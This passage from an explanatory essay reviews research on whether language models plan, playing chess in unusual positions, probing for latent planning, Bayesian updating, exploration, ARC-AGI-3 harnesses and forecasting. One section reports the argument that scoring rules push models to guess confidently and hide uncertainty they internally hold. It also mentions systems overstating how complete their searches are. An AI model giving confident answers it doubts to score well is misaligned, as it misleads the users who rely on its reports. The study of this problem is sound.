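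This may also be why models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps in a study by Corrêa and colleagues. A PDDL file gives every object and place its own name, so the model doesn't have to count identical symbols.

Monti and colleagues observed that in long corridors, the models often repeated the same step or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. This is relevant to planning because a systematic search keeps a record of what it has already tried, and these models evidently didn't keep one reliably.

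### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess positions can vary in familiarity without any change of names, because language models' training data contains a great deal about common openings and nothing about most other positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested several models on three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. A program produced the less familiar positions by playing ten random moves for each side from the start of a game, and the random positions by placing up to ten pieces per side, plus the kings, at random on the board.

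The researchers ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning and with minimal reasoning, which lets it write little text before answering. Stockfish, a chess engine, estimated how much each legal move lost compared with the best one, in units of a pawn's value.

| Positions | Legal moves, minimal reasoning | Legal moves, moderate reasoning | Average loss per legal move, minimal | Average loss per legal move, moderate |
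|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97.0% | 100% | 0.26 pawns | 0.09 pawns |
| Less familiar | 79.0% | 100% | 2.92 pawns | 0.70 pawns |
| Random | 35.0% | 87.6% | 5.37 pawns | 1.86 pawns |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 behaves much as the retrieval reading predicts. It makes illegal moves in almost two thirds of random chess positions, although the rules are the same in every position. Its legal moves in those positions are no better than a random choice. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which Pleiss and colleagues ran only at their lowest reasoning settings, also chose illegal moves in more than half of the random positions. Claude's result was made worse by a tight output limit that cut off 40% of these answers. Not every neural network has this weakness, since Mészáros and colleagues' chess network made legal moves in 90% of positions crowded with knights without writing out any reasoning.

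The random positions differ from the others in more than familiarity. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, which makes most moves illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning chose an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and about 1% of those where it wasn't, so most of its remaining illegal moves involve check. Some of the errors may also come from misreading the board, because the models received each position as a line of text, and that text looks unusual when the position is unusual.

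Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly helps models make better use of what they have memorised. Their evidence is that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning improved GPT-5's play, relative to its starting level, by 22.5% in familiar positions and 3.8% in random ones.

That measure doesn't separate memory from calculation very well, because random positions are harder and even a player who calculates everything would need more work there for the same improvement. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per random one. The reasoning raised the share of legal moves by 3 percentage points in familiar positions and by 53 in random ones, where the model had the least to remember. The larger gain in random positions is hard to explain if reasoning only improves recall, but it makes sense if the model uses the reasoning text to work out where the pieces can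 go.

### Planning inside the network

A language model might also plan without writing the plan down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if it represented a later word in a way that caused it to write that word, and if the same representation also shaped the words before it. As with Leela's network, finding the later word with a probe isn't enough to show planning.

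One test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it produces the noun. "An" is right before "accountant" but would be wrong before "bookkeeper".

Hanna and Ameisen separated the networks' activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. They found features for "accountant" already active at the word "is". Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an". Where a model had wrongly rated "a" as more likely, amplifying the features raised the probability of "an". The largest model correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The features had almost no effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

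Hanna and Ameisen gave models a problem in which there were five dogs and four left. The model has to write "is" instead of "are" because the next word will be "1". This test addresses the objection that the model treats a phrase like "an accountant" as a single long word, since a model would not store "is 1" as a unit. Some of the smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

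The models seldom planned much further than this. In rhyming couplets, they kept track of the sound the second line had to end on. When Hanna and Ameisen changed that sound inside the network, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the models did little to fit the earlier words to the new rhyme. A model was about as likely to reach it from its original line as from the line it wrote after the change. It usually retrieved the sound only near the end of the line.

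Other models may plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen cite a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" inside the model controlled the rhyme of the second line and also shaped the words before it, making the line about hunger.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. A model predicts each word of an existing text, then receives the correct word even if its prediction was wrong. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still gets "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so a poor choice affects what follows and planning may be more useful.

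In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at each point in its chain of thought. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained specially on the test problems. One task was to decide whether a certain digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a list. The probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when they became more than 90% accurate. On other multi-step tasks of this kind, the probes could also predict the answer only in the last step or two. On simpler questions, they found rough hints of the answer early on.

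Xu and colleagues conclude that language models mainly work out the next step. But anyone who is counting does the same. A person given a list of digits can start with a plan, which is to go through the list and keep count, but she doesn't know whether the total is odd or even until the end, because the last digit can change it. Probes for the final answer therefore can't show whether the model had a plan from the start.

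The result is more useful as evidence that, on problems like this, models need to write out text to do the calculation. If a model had already found the answer and was only writing out a justification, the probes should have found the answer early. They didn't, and the models scored close to chance on the counting task when they had to answer without a chain of thought.

### Planning on paper

Most of the planning these studies found seems to happen in the steps the models write out. GPT-5 plays legal chess in random positions only when it can write at length, and the networks whose internals researchers have examined mostly prepare for the next word or short phrase. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, these networks are fairly small. None of the studies examined the internals of GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may plan more before they write.

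An agent that works out the consequences of its actions on paper is still planning. Someone who solves the three-block task by sketching each position has planned the solution, even if she couldn't have solved it in her head.

Leela's tree search is built from single forward passes, and it counts as search because of how the program uses their results. By the same standard, a language model plans if it writes down where an action leads and uses that to choose its actions. This is a reply to the critic who says that the model is only continuing text out of habit, because each written step comes from a network with little foresight. The valid plans for obfuscated tasks are good evidence that the strongest models do plan in this way, since a plan of a hundred steps will hardly ever be valid unless something keeps track of the state.

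Depending on writing has practical drawbacks. A model can run out of room or get stuck in a loop, as the models did on Monti and colleagues' corridor problems. A user who reduces the amount of reasoning to save time or money may also get a system that relies much more on what it remembers.

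## Whether language models act well when they are uncertain

Corrêa and colleagues gave the models every rule, every starting fact and the goal, and the chess positions were also fully visible. But the agent at the two doors had to act before it knew where the tiger was. To do that well, it had to know how sure it was, revise its estimate after each report, and recognise when listening was worth losing a point. In less well-defined situations, an agent also has to forecast, which means estimating the probability of an event without being given the odds.

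A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A doctor may order all the right tests and then misread the results. A weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain may be trustworthy even if she has no way to find out more. Each ability therefore needs its own test, and we can ask whether a store of past answers could pass each one.

### Saying how sure one is

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, it is calibrated at that level, and if it gets only 60 right, it is overconfident. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a set of yes/no questions is perfectly calibrated if she gives "yes" a 50% chance every time and half the answers are "yes".

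Language models often state falsehoods without any sign of doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to the early stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates that look as plausible as the right one. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Statisticians have long used the number of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

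Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because developers mark tests in a way that rewards guessing. Suppose a model has a guess with a 30% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses no points, the guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, on average, and the model should admit it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

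"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that testers state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

| Threshold stated in the question | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
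|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A tester can vary the threshold and check whether the model starts and stops answering at the right points, without asking it for a probability.

On this account, even a perfectly calibrated model would guess on most tests, because their rules make guessing the best decision. A confident wrong answer could therefore come from a model that has no sense of its own uncertainty or from one that has learned not to express it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answer is right, so at least some models seem to have a sense of uncertainty that they don't express. But their argument is about incentives, and they don't report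 an experiment in which new marking rules made a model more honest about its doubts.

Models can also be overconfident about how much they have found. Curation Labs, which built a test called SeekerGym with Google DeepMind, gave AI systems a document and asked them to find everything relevant in it. The company says the best system found less than half of what mattered but still reported high confidence. Judging whether a search is complete is a different skill from judging a single answer, because the system has to estimate how much it hasn't seen. If most new searches still turn up something for the first time, a good deal probably remains.

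If Kalai's birthday isn't in a literal lookup table, the search comes back empty, and the machine can report that. Kalai and colleagues make the same point when they note that a model that only reproduced an error-free text would never state a falsehood. Invented birthdays are therefore evidence that a language model is not just a store of answers. They fit Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval much better, since a system that rebuilds a likely continuation will produce a date whether or not the right one was in its training data.

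### Revising a belief

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a travel assistant thinks that a new customer is equally likely to care most about price or speed. A customer who cares about price picks the cheap, slow flight 80% of the time, and one who cares about speed picks it 30% of the time. After the customer picks the cheap flight once, the probability that she cares about price is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If she picks the cheap flight again, it rises to 88%. If she then picks a fast flight, it falls to 67%. An assistant that ignored the third choice, or forgot the first two, would make worse recommendations.

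*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on recommending flights to a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. The models did far worse than a program that applied Bayes's rule exactly, and most of them improved little after the first round.

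The researchers then trained models to copy the program's recommendations, including the ones that turned out to be wrong. This improved the models a great deal, and more than training on the correct answers did, because the program's choice is always a reasonable response to what the customer has done so far. In the first round nobody can know what the customer wants, so a model that trains on the correct answer has to imitate a choice that the evidence doesn't support. The models trained only on flights, but they also became better at recommending hotels and products from an online shop.

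This is amortised planning applied to beliefs, with exact inference in place of Stockfish's searches. A store of flight recommendations would be useless for choosing hotels, so the models must have learned something more general about adding up evidence from choices. But in the new tasks, as in the old one, a customer with fixed tastes chooses repeatedly from a short list, so the transfer doesn't show that the models would revise a medical diagnosis or a theory in the same way. The first version of the paper dates from early 2025, so the poor scores of untrained models are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

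### Acting to find out

The models in the flight task received evidence whatever they recommended, but an agent often has to give something up to get evidence. Imagine five buttons, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A player who doesn't know which is which presses each once, then always presses the one with the best average so far. The best button has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its first press. If that happens and any other button pays on its first press, the player never presses the best button again, because its average stays at zero while the other button's stays above zero. This alone makes the player abandon the best button permanently about 35% of the time, however long the game lasts. Other unlucky starts, such as one success followed by a run of failures, make the total higher.

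In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 problems of this kind, with the options and all earlier results written into the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it could write a chain of thought and a separate program had replaced the raw list of results with a summary. GPT-4 could evidently make sensible choices from a summary, but it didn't reliably keep track of the results itself.

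A much harder test appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small computer games, successors to Chollet's grid puzzles. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, select a cell or, in some games, undo a move. ARC Prize tells the model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

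The designers took several precautions against stored answers. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The 110 games used for scoring are private and deliberately differ from the 25 public ones. To check that two games were really different, the designers considered whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also aimed for levels that random key presses would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts.

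ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing a human player's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. It stops the model after about five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least about 4% (one fifth, squared). At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to figures that ARC Prize revised in April. Finishing every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored about 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have failed to finish most levels.

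ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name reached 30.2% later that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions, and 99.9% under different conditions. On 96% of levels in one of its near-perfect runs, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who had completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain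 more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which steps remained. In separate runs where it could also write and run code, it built a route-finder for a maze with guards and added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed, whereas on the retrieval reading a model would be expected to persist with a familiar plan even when the results contradicted it.

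Because the games were private, Astra was very unlikely to be retrieving solutions. It could still have drawn on many game mechanics it already knew, such as keys that rotate a part or guards that follow a route, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. The same doubt applies to the older ARC puzzles, where ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code even though the prompt didn't mention it. But Astra still had to act to find out which mechanics each new game contained, and it needed fewer actions than most people did.

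However, the games test only uncertainty about fixed rules that involve no chance, so a single press can show for certain what a key does in a given situation. With the five buttons, by contrast, a player would need to press each one nearly 50 times before the gap between 60% and 40% was twice the typical error in measuring it. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a model can discover unknown rules, but it doesn't show that the weakness Krishnamurthy and colleagues found has gone.

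Discovering rules is also separate from using them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of text games with hidden rules, compares a model's progress with and without an explanation of the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to beat one game even with the rules explained, so exploration can't have been its only problem there. *DiG-bench* also converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and in that form people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. Some of the models' early trouble may therefore have come from reading the original grid of 4,096 cells.

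### What the harness adds

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This is the software that passes it each new screen, sends its chosen action to the game and controls how much of the past it can see. Much of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what past information the harness gives the model.

OpenAI examined this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The official harness showed the model its past moves and brief notes on them, but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

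The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores exclude company-specific features to keep comparisons between models fair. For Astra, ARC Prize published results from two setups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations.

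| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects how well the model does with the Provider Adapter, but it matters a great deal with the Standard harness, although there the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. The likely explanation, which OpenAI gave for the earlier model, is that an agent that keeps its understanding of a game has little to work out before each move, while one that loses it has to rebuild it from notes every time. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

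TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Whether the harness counts as part of the system depends on what it contains. Some contain a strategy that a person worked out for particular games. ARC Prize tested one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the builders had supplied the skill, and it didn't carry over. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the screen well enough to play at least that game.

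The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. It gives the model a memory, which human testers also have. People who use the company's products get the same features. The adapter's score is the better measure of what Astra can do as a working system. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and for testing whether a model writes down what it will need when nothing else will be kept.

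Other harnesses are harder to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. This method would suit many problems besides games, but people chose it for the model, whereas Astra adopted a similar method by itself when it could run code. The 99% score is self-reported, comes from the easier public games, and counts the better of two attempts on games where the first went badly.

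### Picking up the piece

Roboticists have a different complaint about tests like these. *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) takes up Brooks's argument that chess programs avoid the hard part of intelligence because people give them the position. Tellex was playing chess with her nephew on a Star Wars set, and neither could tell which pieces were which. ChatGPT couldn't work out the position from a photograph either. Tellex and her nephew picked up the figures and looked at the symbols on their bases, which showed that Chewbacca was a knight and the Stormtrooper a pawn.

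Tellex and Watkins write that ChatGPT could ask someone to turn a piece over but couldn't do it itself, "at least not yet". They argue that a robot needs to take actions like this, and that its designers should explicitly represent what it knows and doesn't know, as in the tiger problem.

Deciding to gather information is different from being able to gather it. In their example, ChatGPT noticed that it couldn't identify the pieces and asked about them, but it had no hand to touch them with. A person discussing a chessboard over the telephone has the same limitation, and we wouldn't say that she can't cope with uncertainty. But many facts are available only to an agent that can move and touch things, and learning which movement will reveal a fact may be much harder than asking a question.

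Language models have since become better at controlling robots. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the version before it and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The score measures task performance and doesn't show whether the model would think to look under a piece when it was unsure.

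### Forecasting

Forecasting is the hardest of the four abilities to fake with stored answers, because nobody has the answer yet when the forecaster replies. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, on average. Saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25. Unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this rule rewards calibration, because forecasters get the best average score by reporting exactly how sure they are.

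Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting contests. ForecastBench has two sets of questions, one that a program generates from statistics such as share prices and economic data, and one that comes from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the statistical questions in May 2026. Later, a system from the company Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

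Stored knowledge can help a lot with the statistical questions. If a share price has risen in 55% of past months, a forecaster who gives a 55% chance of a rise every month will do respectably without understanding the company, and a table of past frequencies could produce the same forecasts. Market questions tend to concern particular events, such as an election, that have no long series of past results to consult. A system that can see the current market price could still score well by copying it, so the most informative test is whether its forecasts are more accurate than the price.

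Results are more mixed in contests against people who enter voluntarily. The website Metaculus holds a Cup of about fifty questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the last Cup before the summer of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. The article calls this a statistical dead heat. Over fifty questions, luck can decide the order of forecasters with similar skill. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 per question on average, and the gap typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next. By a rough calculation, the better forecaster would still finish behind about one time in four.

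Rankings in these Cups can also make bots look better than they are. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was a regular participant, and it finished below the middle of that group.

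Professional forecasters working as a team had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to that point, and they were ahead again in Metaculus's contest of early 2026, in which 173 bots forecast nearly 300 questions. The later ForecastBench result is consistent with this, since the questions and opponents were different and the AI systems were improving from month to month. Averaging several people's forecasts also cancels some of their separate mistakes, which gives a team an advantage over its members. Bots built on the same few language models probably make many of the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts helps less.
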